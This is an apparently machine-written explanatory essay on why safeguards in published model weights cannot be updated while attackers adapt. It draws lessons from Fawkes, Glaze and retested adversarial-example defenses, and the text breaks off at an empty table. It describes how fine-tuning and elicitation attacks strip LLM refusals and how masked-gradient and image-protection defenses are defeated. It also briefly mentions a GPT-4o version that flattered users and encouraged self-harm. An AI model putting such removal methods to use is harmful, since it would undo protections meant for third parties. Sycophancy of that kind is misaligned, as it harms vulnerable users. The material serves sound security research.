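# Safeguards in released model weights: a fixed defense against attackers who keep adapting

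## What becomes fixed when weights are published

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers over trillions of words of text until the program predicts text well, and the finished list fits in an ordinary file. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

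Developers distribute such models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and people send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download an open-weight model's file, run it and alter it. Both kinds usually come with safeguards, which are meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks such as making a weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that when somebody finds a way past a safeguard, the host of a closed model can "universally roll out fixes", while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Nobody can recall the weights after release. The safeguard in a downloaded file stays as it was on release day, and people who want to remove it can keep working on it.

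### Safeguards inside the file and around the model

Some safeguards are part of the weights. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training text so that the model has less of it to learn. OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the training data for gpt-oss, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The developer later fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. These can include refusals of harmful requests, answers that human raters preferred, and known tricks for getting around refusals paired with the responses the developer wants. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same billions of weights as the ability to write code, not in a separate component, and more training can change either one.

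The provider of a hosted model can also screen requests and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, check who its customers are, and cut off those who abuse the service. These safeguards depend on every request passing through the provider's machines. A developer may publish a filter with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable it.

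| Safeguard | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Before launch, and again for each new version | Before release only |
| Training the model to refuse | Before launch, and again at any time | Before release only; holders can train it away |
| Input and output filters | The provider runs and updates them | Holders can switch them off |
| Monitoring of use | The provider sees the requests | No central point sees them |
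| Identity checks and account bans | Available | No accounts exist |
| Patch or return to an older version | Reaches every user | Reaches those who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | Ends access | Ends downloads from cooperating sites; copies remain |

For a released model, then, whatever is going to hold against a determined user has to be in the file on the first day.

### Threat models, adaptive attacks and success rates

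A claim that a safeguard is strong means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In research on image recognition, a typical threat model lets the attacker change each pixel only slightly. Somebody who fools the system by repainting the whole picture may have learned something useful but has not broken the defense, because the claim made for it covered only slight changes.

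*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) gives a threat model for open weights. The attacker has the weights file, controls all later training, and wants a model that complies with harmful requests while keeping its general ability. If the attacker gets a model that says harmful things but is no longer useful, the defense has succeeded.

Carlini and colleagues also want defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. With published weights, the attacker is close to having this knowledge already, because they can inspect every number. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak, but a developer can't replace a secret in a file that other people already have.

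An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows which small changes to an image would most increase the classifier's error. Some defenses suppress the gradient, and the standard attack then fails. An attacker who knows this can estimate the gradient from the classifier's answers and find the inputs that fool it, which the defense never removed. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks does not do.

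The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the behavior the defense was meant to prevent. If a tester sends 100 harmful requests under some attack and gets 40 harmful answers, the rate is 0.40. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a team whose new attack method scores 0.65 against a rival's 0.40 on the same system. These scores describe what happened with the requests, settings and judge of success used in the tests. They can support the claim that the new method is better in general only if both measure the same thing.

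Attack success rates from different tests often don't measure the same thing. One tester may count a single try per request, while another counts the attack as successful if any of several tries works. If each try works 5% of the time, independently of the others, then fifty tries per request raise the success rate against the same model to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The rate also depends on the judge, which is usually an imperfect program standing in for an expert's decision about what counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues consider only attacks made through prompts, not attacks on the weights, but a success rate for a fine-tuning attack should also come with a statement of how much training was done, on what data, and who scored the results.

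### The order of moves

Zloczower and colleagues, who surveyed fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning, state that the defender commits to a defense before releasing the weights. The attacker then looks at the released weights and decides what to do, including how long to train.

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) describes it for machine learning. A leader, knowing that a follower exists, picks a strategy to keep some payoff low. The follower sees that choice and picks the strategy that makes the payoff highest. If the sets of strategies are compact and the payoff is continuous, the leader has a best choice, which is the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad.

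The textbook game fits open weights except in one important respect. The game's definition includes the follower's full set of strategies, so the leader can plan against all of them, but a developer who publishes weights knows only the attack methods that exist so far.

The point can be made exact. Write θ for the weights, which the defender chooses once, and A(t) for the set of attack methods available at time t after release. Let s(θ, a) be the success rate of method a against θ under a fixed threat model. The worst-case success rate at time t is

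R(θ, t) = max s(θ, a), taken over all a in A(t),

and the strength of the safeguard is 1 − R(θ, t). People publish attack methods, and nobody can unpublish them, so everything in A(t) is also in A(t + 1). The maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller than the maximum over a set inside it. Hence R(θ, t + 1) ≥ R(θ, t). The strength of a fixed safeguard can stay level or fall, and its strength on release day is a ceiling.

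Suppose two attacks on a safeguard exist on release day, and they succeed 4% and 9% of the time. The safeguard's strength is 91%, the failure rate of the more successful attack. If an attack published a year later succeeds 3% of the time, strength stays at 91%. If it succeeds 60% of the time, strength drops to 40%. No new attack can raise strength above 91%, because the one that succeeds 9% of the time is still available.

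This argument shows that a fixed safeguard can weaken over time but cannot grow stronger. It does not show how fast a safeguard will weaken, or that every safeguard will, because it does not rule out one that no method could defeat. Estimating how often and how fast fixed defenses fail requires historical evidence.

The result also concerns the best available attack, not the amount of harm people do. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Harm from a model could well decline over the years even as its safeguard gets weaker, for instance because users move on to newer models.

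The threat model also has to stay the same throughout an evaluation. If researchers tighten the definition of a successful attack halfway through, for example by requiring that the altered model keep its general ability, the measured success rate may drop even if the safeguard hasn't improved. The attacker's budget has to be fixed too. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, no safeguard can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources, so a useful claim has to include how much effort the safeguard withstands.

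Testing adds a second gap because the developer tries a set K of known attacks before release, which is usually a small part of A(0) and at most all of it. Since every attack in K is also in A(0), the highest success rate in K cannot exceed the highest in A(0). The test therefore measures the safeguard's strength correctly or overestimates it.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of risk for image classifiers. The true adversarial risk is the average loss when each input is replaced by the worst one within an allowed distance. The other is the risk a tester measures with one particular attack, which is a lower bound on the true risk. They call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A tester can't tell from a good result alone whether few harmful inputs exist or many exist that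 the attack failed to find.

Measurement error complicates this a little. A judge that counts useless answers as successful attacks will make a safeguard look weaker than it is, and a small sample can err in either direction. The choice of attacks causes the one-sided bias, which a larger sample does not remove.

Safeguards can be vulnerable to known techniques from the day the weights are published. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined safeguards designed to stop attackers from teaching a model harmful behavior through fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and tried to draw out harmful knowledge that the models already had. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three sets of harmful requests. The techniques were well known, but nobody had systematically tried them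 on these safeguards, so the earlier low rates reflected the choice of tests as much as the models.

### What a hosted provider can do instead

A hosted provider can choose new weights in every period, so one θ becomes a series θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The relevant quantity is then R(θₜ, t), which can fall as well as rise. When a new attack method appears, the provider can train against it, add a filter, or restore an older version. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. The rollback addressed a defect, but a provider would use the same remedy against an attack.

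An attacker who can only send requests also cannot edit the weights, which removes whole classes of method from A(t). The exclusion is incomplete because some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used it to get past safeguards.

Hosting a model does not by itself make it secure. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers update models against newly discovered weaknesses and attackers look for new ones. A provider can keep updating its defenses, but one that doesn't is a static defender too. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, criticizes deployed defenses because they typically retain nothing from the attempts they have blocked or let through, while attackers revise their prompts after each failure. Adaptive attacks defeated both static defenses in the paper's experiment. When a provider does respond, its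 security depends heavily on exposure time, the interval between the discovery of an attack and the patch.

### Change, recall and observation

Once a developer publishes weights, it cannot change the safeguard in copies that others hold, get those copies back, or see what their holders do with them. People who call a release irreversible often treat these three limits as one, but they are separate. A provider that hosts a model and never updates it has a fixed safeguard, but can still monitor the model's use and shut it down. If a provider promises customers not to record their requests, it gives up that monitoring and keeps the ability to patch or withdraw the model.

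The inequality above describes the developer's inability to change a published safeguard. The developer can release a better-protected second version, but the first remains in circulation, and attackers choose which one to attack. The new release helps only to the extent that attackers need abilities the old model lacks.

Developers cannot recall copies of published weights, so the exposure has no end date. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from one hosting site. OpenAI acknowledged when it released the model that once determined attackers had the weights, it would be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

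People who run a model on their own machines send no requests to the developer, so the developer cannot see how they use it. This privacy benefits a hospital or a law firm with confidential files, but it also leaves the developer with no account to close and no record of which attacks people are using, so the developer has to hear from somebody else if the safeguard fails.

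## Fawkes, LowKey and Glaze: protections attached to published images

Someone who posts a photograph online has to protect it beforehand, because they cannot alter copies that other people have already downloaded. A developer who publishes model weights is in much the same position. Since 2020, university researchers have released free programs that make small changes to pictures so that AI systems trained on them learn the wrong thing. People have downloaded these programs more than a million times. Other researchers then tested whether the protection lasts, and their results are clear early evidence of how a defense fares when it cannot be updated.

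### How the tools alter a picture

A face recognition system uses a neural network, called a feature extractor, to turn each picture of a face into a list of numbers called features. Two pictures of the same person should get similar features. The company running the system keeps a gallery of named faces, often copied from social media. The system identifies a new face by finding the gallery picture with the closest features.

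Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, set out to spoil the gallery. A user runs their program, also called Fawkes, on their photographs before posting them. For each photograph x, the program takes a picture x_T of somebody who looks quite different and searches for a change δ that makes

Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ))

as small as possible while keeping |δ| < ρ. Here Φ is a feature extractor, Dist is the distance between two lists of features, and ρ limits how visible the change may be. Friends still see the user in the altered picture, but its features are close to the stranger's. A company that trains on such pictures attaches the user's name to the wrong features, and its system then fails to match an ordinary photograph from a street camera. Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection however the company trained its model, and 100% against commercial services from Microsoft,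 Amazon and Face++.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) pushed the features of the altered picture as far as possible from those of the original, instead of toward a stranger's. It did this against four feature extractors at once, in the hope that a change that fooled all four would also fool a company's secret one. In the paper's test, Amazon's service correctly identified 0.6% of new photographs of people who used LowKey, compared with 93.7% without protection. Microsoft's identified 0.1%, compared with 90.5%.

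Cherepanova and colleagues ran the same test on Fawkes at its strongest setting, when it was about six months old, and the two services still recognized 77.5% and 74.2% of the photographs. They point out that Fawkes's developers had tested it against commercial services with a gallery of only 50 images, far smaller than a real system would use.

### The static game and the dynamic game

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a good test of this kind leaves out the most important thing, what happens later. It describes the usual test as a game with a single round, which it calls the static game. The user alters a set of pictures X into X_adv. The trainer, whoever builds the recognition system, collects X_adv along with the right names and trains a model f. Somebody then shows f an unaltered picture of the user. The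 user wins if f gets the name wrong and the altered pictures still look much like the originals.

Their dynamic game has many rounds. In each round, the user posts new pictures, perhaps altered with a better tool, and the trainer adds them to a growing collection. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the trainer keeps all the earlier pictures and the user cannot change them.

Suppose the user uses one tool in rounds 1 and 2 and switches to a better one in round 3. In round 5 the trainer finds a training method that resists the first tool. The trainer can then train on the pictures from rounds 1 and 2, ignore the later ones, and recognize the user from then on. The better tool makes no difference as long as the user's face still resembles the old pictures. Faces change slowly enough for this to work. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which a system trained on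 pictures of people at 20 could reliably recognize them at 30.

The inequality for released weights extends to this case. Let θⱼ be the altered pictures posted in round j, let A(t) be the training methods that exist at time t, and let s be the rate at which the trainer identifies the user. The best result open to the trainer at time t is

max s(θⱼ, a), taken over all j ≤ t and all a in A(t).

Both sets only grow, so this maximum never falls. A stronger tool adds a batch of pictures that the trainer will find hard to use, and the trainer is free not to use it. (A trainer who can't tell which batch is usable may choose badly, so the maximum describes what is possible and not what every trainer achieves.)

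This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that no arms race will follow. In an arms race, each side can respond to the other's last move. Here, the user's response protects only pictures that nobody has collected yet, while the trainer can apply new discoveries to every picture already collected. Someone who records encrypted messages today, hoping to decrypt them on a future computer, is counting on the same advantage. The order is reversed when a person wears specially patterned glasses in front of a camera, because the recognition system is fixed first, as defended image classifiers were in earlier years.

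A trainer can defeat these tools in two ways. An adaptive trainer studies the tool, which is possible because Fawkes and LowKey have to be public to be useful. Anyone can run them on other people's pictures, collect matching altered and unaltered versions, and train a model to treat the two alike. An oblivious trainer knows nothing about the tool, but waits for better recognition models and tries them on the old pictures. A tool with secret randomness for each user would not stop an oblivious trainer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concede that it might stop an adaptive one, though nobody had built such a tool.

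### The face recognition experiments

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both strategies on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They chose 20 celebrities to play the user, one at a time. For each, they altered the 70% of that person's pictures used for training, with a tool at its strongest setting, and left everybody else's pictures alone. They then tested whether the system could identify the person in the remaining 30%, and averaged the error rates across the 20 users. A high error rate means good protection.

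The tools worked against an ordinary model called WebFace. The system misidentified 55% to 77% of the protected users' pictures, compared with 8% for people without protection. The adaptive trainer then ran the tools on pictures of 265 other celebrities and trained WebFace further on the results. After that, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector for altered pictures, which reached 99.8% precision and recall on people who were not in its training data. A trainer could use it to discard the altered pictures and keep any unaltered ones.

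Against the oblivious trainer, the results depended on the face recognition model. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the model it had targeted. A major update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on the newer model it targeted and also worked against several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, which was published in March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recognition model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made from CLIP, a general image-and-text model that OpenAI had released in January 2021. That model's error rate was 16% for people protected by LowKey, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

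The dates don't quite fit the idea that a trainer only had to wait for newer models. MagFace came out eight months after the original Fawkes but a month before the Fawkes update that failed against it, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. Strictly, these results show that the tools did not work against models their developers hadn't planned for. The CLIP model also took work that a trainer who was only waiting might not have done. Fine-tuning it on faces made it accurate but removed most of its resistance to LowKey, and the researchers restored that resistance by blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

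A side experiment on pictures of everyday objects gives better evidence of how such protections hold up over time. The researchers altered the pictures to fool four image classifiers of the kind available in 2015. The right answer was among the classifiers' top five guesses 93% of the time before the change and never afterwards. The researchers then tested the same altered pictures on fourteen later models. A model from December 2015 had the right answer in its top five 36% of the time, and one from October 2020 did 86% of the time. Progress was uneven, with a 2019 model at 61%, but later models generally did better, and the gains came from ordinary improvements in image recognition.

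Updating Fawkes could not restore protection to pictures that users had already posted, and by the time of the update, people had downloaded the original version 500,000 times. When a user had altered all their pictures with the updated version, the model it targeted made errors 100% of the time. When the original version had altered half of the pictures and the update the other half, the error rate was 6%. A single unaltered picture online was also enough to break the protection, and most people already have several.

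The experiments protected one person at a time and used pictures already cropped and aligned, which may have made the trainer's task easier. But the system had to name the right person on its first guess, while police can work through a list of fifty. The main results also held on a second set of pictures, showing 150 celebrities. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people who want protection from face recognition need legislation.

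### Glaze and the imitation of style

Artists face a similar problem with image generators. A forger can take a public model such as Stable Diffusion, fine-tune it on as few as 20 of an artist's works in under 20 minutes, and produce new pictures in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe a tool that the laboratory behind Fawkes built against this. Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in a different style, say Van Gogh's. It then looks for a small change to the original that gives it the features of the restyled copy. If Ω(x, T) is the artwork x redone in style T, the program minimizes

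Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)))

subject to a limit on |δ|. The formula is nearly the one used in Fawkes. Because the restyled copy has the same subject as the original, the change is concentrated on the style, and a forger's model learns a muddle of two styles.

Glaze's developers, Shan and colleagues, knew about the face recognition results and tested Glaze against the adaptive training method. Artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. The developers gave a sensible explanation for the difference. A recognition system only has to output a name, and it often still gets the name right when the alteration has been weakened. But any remaining distortion changes a generator's output, and a slightly spoiled picture is of little use to a forger. Overall, they reported success above 92% in normal use and above 85% against the countermeasures they tried.

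*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze again, along with two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Like Glaze, Mist targets the part of the generator that encodes pictures, while Anti-DreamBooth, built to prevent fake pictures of people, targets a different part. The researchers protected 18 works by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected works, either directly or after cleaning them with one of four methods built mostly from ready-made image software.

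For each of ten prompts, five paid annotators compared a picture made from protected art with one made from the same artist's unprotected art. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture made from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no visible difference, and a rate near zero means it worked very well. The table gives averages over the ten artists. Annotators voted separately on picture quality and on how well the picture matched the artist's style.

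| Tool | Fine-tuned directly (quality / style) | After the best single cleaning method | Best of four methods per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 56.6% / 51.2% |
| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the forger's success, because it compares the best of four attempts on protected art with a single attempt on unprotected art. The result is still relevant, since a real forger can also try four times. The middle column is the fairer comparison, and it shows that most of the protection is gone.

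The first column may be the most damaging result for Glaze, because nobody was trying to get around the protection in those runs. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of 10% at most, and they attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software. The forger chooses that software, and the artist never finds out which one was used.

Protection varied considerably between artists. When Glaze was applied to one contemporary artist's work, the best cleaning method received only 12% of the votes on quality, though the generator imitated that artist poorly even from unprotected works. Most of the annotators were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study that showed the tools' limits.

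The cleaning methods relied on techniques that existed before the tools came out. The study therefore shows a gap between the attacks that developers test and the attacks already available on release day, not the defeat of Glaze by a later discovery. The developers of Glaze and Mist had considered methods closely related to the successful ones and reported that their tools withstood them.

### What an update can reach

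Shan and colleagues wrote in their paper that a later countermeasure might overcome Glaze and leave previously protected art vulnerable, and the project's website still describes Glaze as "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry". When Hönig and colleagues shared their results before publication, Glaze's developers confirmed that the strongest cleaning method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They then released version 2.1, adjusted to resist that method.

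In their reply on the Glaze website, the developers also object that the method often damages the picture, especially faces and textured work, and that it works best on smooth, flat colors. This matters because Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 and the second version of Mist on the work of only one artist, who draws in a cartoon style. Their test is therefore weak evidence that the updates failed in general. The evidence for Glaze 2.1 is also weak, since the reply offers sample pictures and no user study.

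The larger disagreement is about whether temporary protection is worth having. Glaze's developers compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which nobody expects to be future-proof, and say that artists will update their tools and treat their pictures again. But while an antivirus update reaches the computer that needs protecting, treating a picture again replaces only the copy on the artist's own website. A forger keeps any copy downloaded earlier, and Hönig and colleagues add that internet archives may hold the old version too. Version 2.1 can therefore protect new work, and old work from people who have not downloaded it yet, but not the copies a forger already has.

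The developers are still right that artists are losing work now, and a tool that fails in two years may have prevented some harm in the meantime. Whether a particular artist gains depends on what they would have done without it. An artist who has to post work to find customers loses little by using Glaze, but one who posts only because they trust the tool may end up worse off. Both kinds of artist exist, since 53% of the artists who posted online in the survey by Shan and colleagues expected to reduce or remove their work there.

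Later research has mostly found weaknesses in the tools. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) developed an adaptive attack. They used the public tools to produce protected pictures, then trained a model to recognize and remove the traces of protection. On NightShade, a related tool meant to corrupt models that train on a picture, their method detected 99.98% of the protected images with no false positives. They report that it also works against Glaze. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the method succeeds because the protections leave traces more regular than the pictures underneath. The Glaze team keeps its code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, but this attack needs only the tool's output.

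*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of the trainer who waits. The researchers used general image-editing models, not built to remove protections, and applied the same approach in eight case studies covering six protection schemes. It outperformed four specialized removal methods, including LightShed on pictures protected with Mist. Larger and more advanced editing models removed more of the protection, as expected if waiting helps the trainer. The age of the protections doesn't fully explain these results, because three of the schemes had appeared only in 2025.

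Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design protections that would withstand their own attack, for two schemes, and failed both times. They found one promising approach, which is to place the changes in the broad, smooth parts of an image's signal instead of its fine detail. But VINE, the existing watermark that works this way, failed under an even simpler alteration.

### How far the comparison with model weights goes

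Like the user and the artist, a model developer has to release a defense before attackers respond to it, and has just as little control over the copies. But a face recognition company wants to identify a particular person and needs pictures of that person, whereas someone who wants an AI model's help with a harmful task usually doesn't care which model provides it. Waiting two years may therefore give an attacker of this kind access to a newer model that is more capable and less protected, as well as a better method for stripping an old model's safeguards.

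Old material also loses value at different speeds. A face stays recognizable for a decade or more. Artistic style is less stable. More than 81% of the artists whom Shan and colleagues surveyed said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about the theft of their old styles. An old language model falls further behind new ones every year, but it keeps its abilities. If it could give real help with making a weapon when it was released, it still can, unless that help no longer works or no longer adds anything. The comparison with faces is closest for such abilities and weakest for tasks where only the best current model is of much use.

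Image protections also have a handicap that model safeguards need not share. The altered picture must still look right to people, so it still contains the information that the user wants to hide from the machine. Since a friend can recognize the face, recognition is clearly possible, and the only open question is when software will manage it. A safeguard that trains a model to refuse may have a similar weakness, because the knowledge behind the refusal is still in the weights. But a developer, unlike someone who posts a recognizable photograph of themselves, can also try to leave the dangerous knowledge out by filtering the training data, so that an attacker has to supply what is missing.

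## Defenses against adversarial examples, 2016 to 2020

Researchers who try to make image classifiers harder to fool also have to act before their attackers do. They publish a defense with a figure for how well it works, and other people then look for an attack that lowers the figure. Four papers published between 2017 and 2020 reported such attacks on dozens of defenses. The work is old, the classifiers were small, most of the images were icon-sized, and one of the retesting teams doubted that any deployed system relied on the defenses it had broken. The papers are still useful because they record how the teams chose the defenses, what the developers had claimed, and how much of each claim held up.

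### Pictures that fool a classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that looks ordinary but gets the wrong label because somebody has changed its pixels slightly. Most papers limit how much each pixel value can change. If the values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), a change people can hardly see.

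Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which

c(x + δ) = y for every δ with |δ| ≤ ε.

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, c(x + δ) is the classifier's answer to the changed picture, and |δ| is the largest change to any pixel value. Testers can't try every δ, so they run an attack and count the pictures the classifier still gets right, which gives an upper limit on the true figure.

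Most of the retests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of defended classifiers on these pictures. The undefended network in its table labels 94.78% of ordinary pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy (the share it labels correctly under attack) is 0.00%.

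### How a defense can hide the gradient

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing them at random rarely fools a classifier. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), instead follows the classifier's gradient in many small steps while keeping the changes within the limit ε.

A defense can suppress the gradient without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose the score for "truck" is a single number x, and the defense rounds it down to three decimals, so that f(x) = ⌊1000x⌋/1000. The graph of f is a fine staircase with zero slope almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows the slope never moves. Yet the scores and labels are practically the same as before. An attacker who compares two points further apart gets (f(0.6) − f(0.5)) / 0.1 = 1, which is the slope of the original score.

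Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which defenses obscure gradients, and they found a way around each. Some defenses include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient, so they calculated the gradient with a smooth stand-in for that step. Others make random choices each time they process a picture, so that a gradient calculated for one set of choices is wrong for the next. Here they averaged over the random choices. Still others run the picture through so many computations in a row that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. For these, they rewrote the problem to remove the long chain of computations.

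Masking also leaves traces in test results. An attacker who can use the gradient should do at least as well as one who can't, and an attacker who can change the picture without limit should always succeed. If results show otherwise, the attack failed for technical reasons. A 2019 paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 for a defense based on error-correcting codes. At that ε, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform gray, which reduces a classifier with ten labels to about 10% accuracy. The paper nevertheless presented its graph as evidence that the defense did not rely on masking.

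### The retests of 2017 and 2018

By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject the examples instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors, from the first seven papers to propose this, against an attacker who doesn't know a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the detection method but doesn't have the trained detector.

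Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples with a stronger general-purpose attack than the developers had used. Six did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detectors. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for each detector, they got past all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

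How well one detector worked depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Grosse and colleagues had trained a classifier to give adversarial examples their own label. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had made for the original classifier. When they aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the picture was only 10% larger. The classifier had learned to recognize the examples that one attack produced against one network, but the attack produced different examples against the retrained network.

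Athalye and colleagues examined the papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. They excluded two that came with mathematical proofs, which left nine. This was the cleanest selection rule of the four retests, because the team could not pick papers that looked weak. One of the nine proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, which its authors did not consider a defense. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

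Some developers had considered and ruled out the attack that later succeeded against their defense. One defense resized and padded each picture at random, and its developers called an attack that covered many of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over the choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. Another defense, PixelDefend, cleaned each picture with a generative model before classifying it. Its developers had argued that an attack on the whole system would require too much computation and that the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 46% to 9%.

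The two ICLR papers whose claims held up both used adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly.

### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

An obvious reply to these results was that developers had tested their defenses badly and would learn to test them better. Their testing did change. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no paper on defenses included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

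Tramèr and colleagues therefore retested thirteen defenses from this better-tested generation. Each had been accepted at the ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS conference, and each illustrated a distinct idea. When two defenses seemed likely to fail in the same way, the team kept only one, and it reported on every defense it had chosen at the start. All thirteen were weaker than claimed. The developers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The sample is weak evidence of how often defenses fail in general, because the team picked it for variety. That variety also makes it unlikely that a single shared flaw explains the result.

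Xiao and colleagues designed one of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, to mask the gradient. Each layer of a neural network normally passes its positive numbers on to the next layer and replaces the negative ones with zero. In k-Winners-Take-All, each layer passes on only its k largest numbers, about a tenth of them in the strongest version. A tiny change to the picture can alter which numbers are largest, which makes the output jump. Xiao and colleagues claimed that the defense, combined with adversarial training, had 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

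Xiao and colleagues ran attacks that follow the gradient, with 20 to 40 steps and no repeated attempts. They also trained a separate copy of the network, made adversarial examples for the copy, and tried them on the original. They considered this the strongest attack available to someone who cannot use the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ a great deal internally, and adversarial examples made for one typically fool the other less than half the time. Such an attack can hardly disprove a claim of 50% robustness. Xiao and colleagues did not test attacks that query the defended network itself and use the changes in its answers.

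In the retest, the standard attack with 400 steps still found adversarial examples only by luck. The team then plotted the classifier's error around a few pictures and saw flat stretches broken by sudden jumps. The gradient on a flat stretch gives no information about the error beyond it, so the team used 20,000 random changes to each picture to estimate the overall slope around it, and followed that slope instead. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

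With adversarial training alone, a network of this design keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all the protection. Adversarial training teaches a classifier using adversarial examples found by an attack, and k-Winners-Take-All kept that attack from finding them. Athalye and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2018 with thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its claimed accuracy with adversarial training was 80%, but the retest measured 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone.

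The table shows six of the thirteen defenses, all tested on CIFAR-10. The limit ε was about 0.031 for every defense except ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defense | Claimed accuracy | After the retest | Main weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
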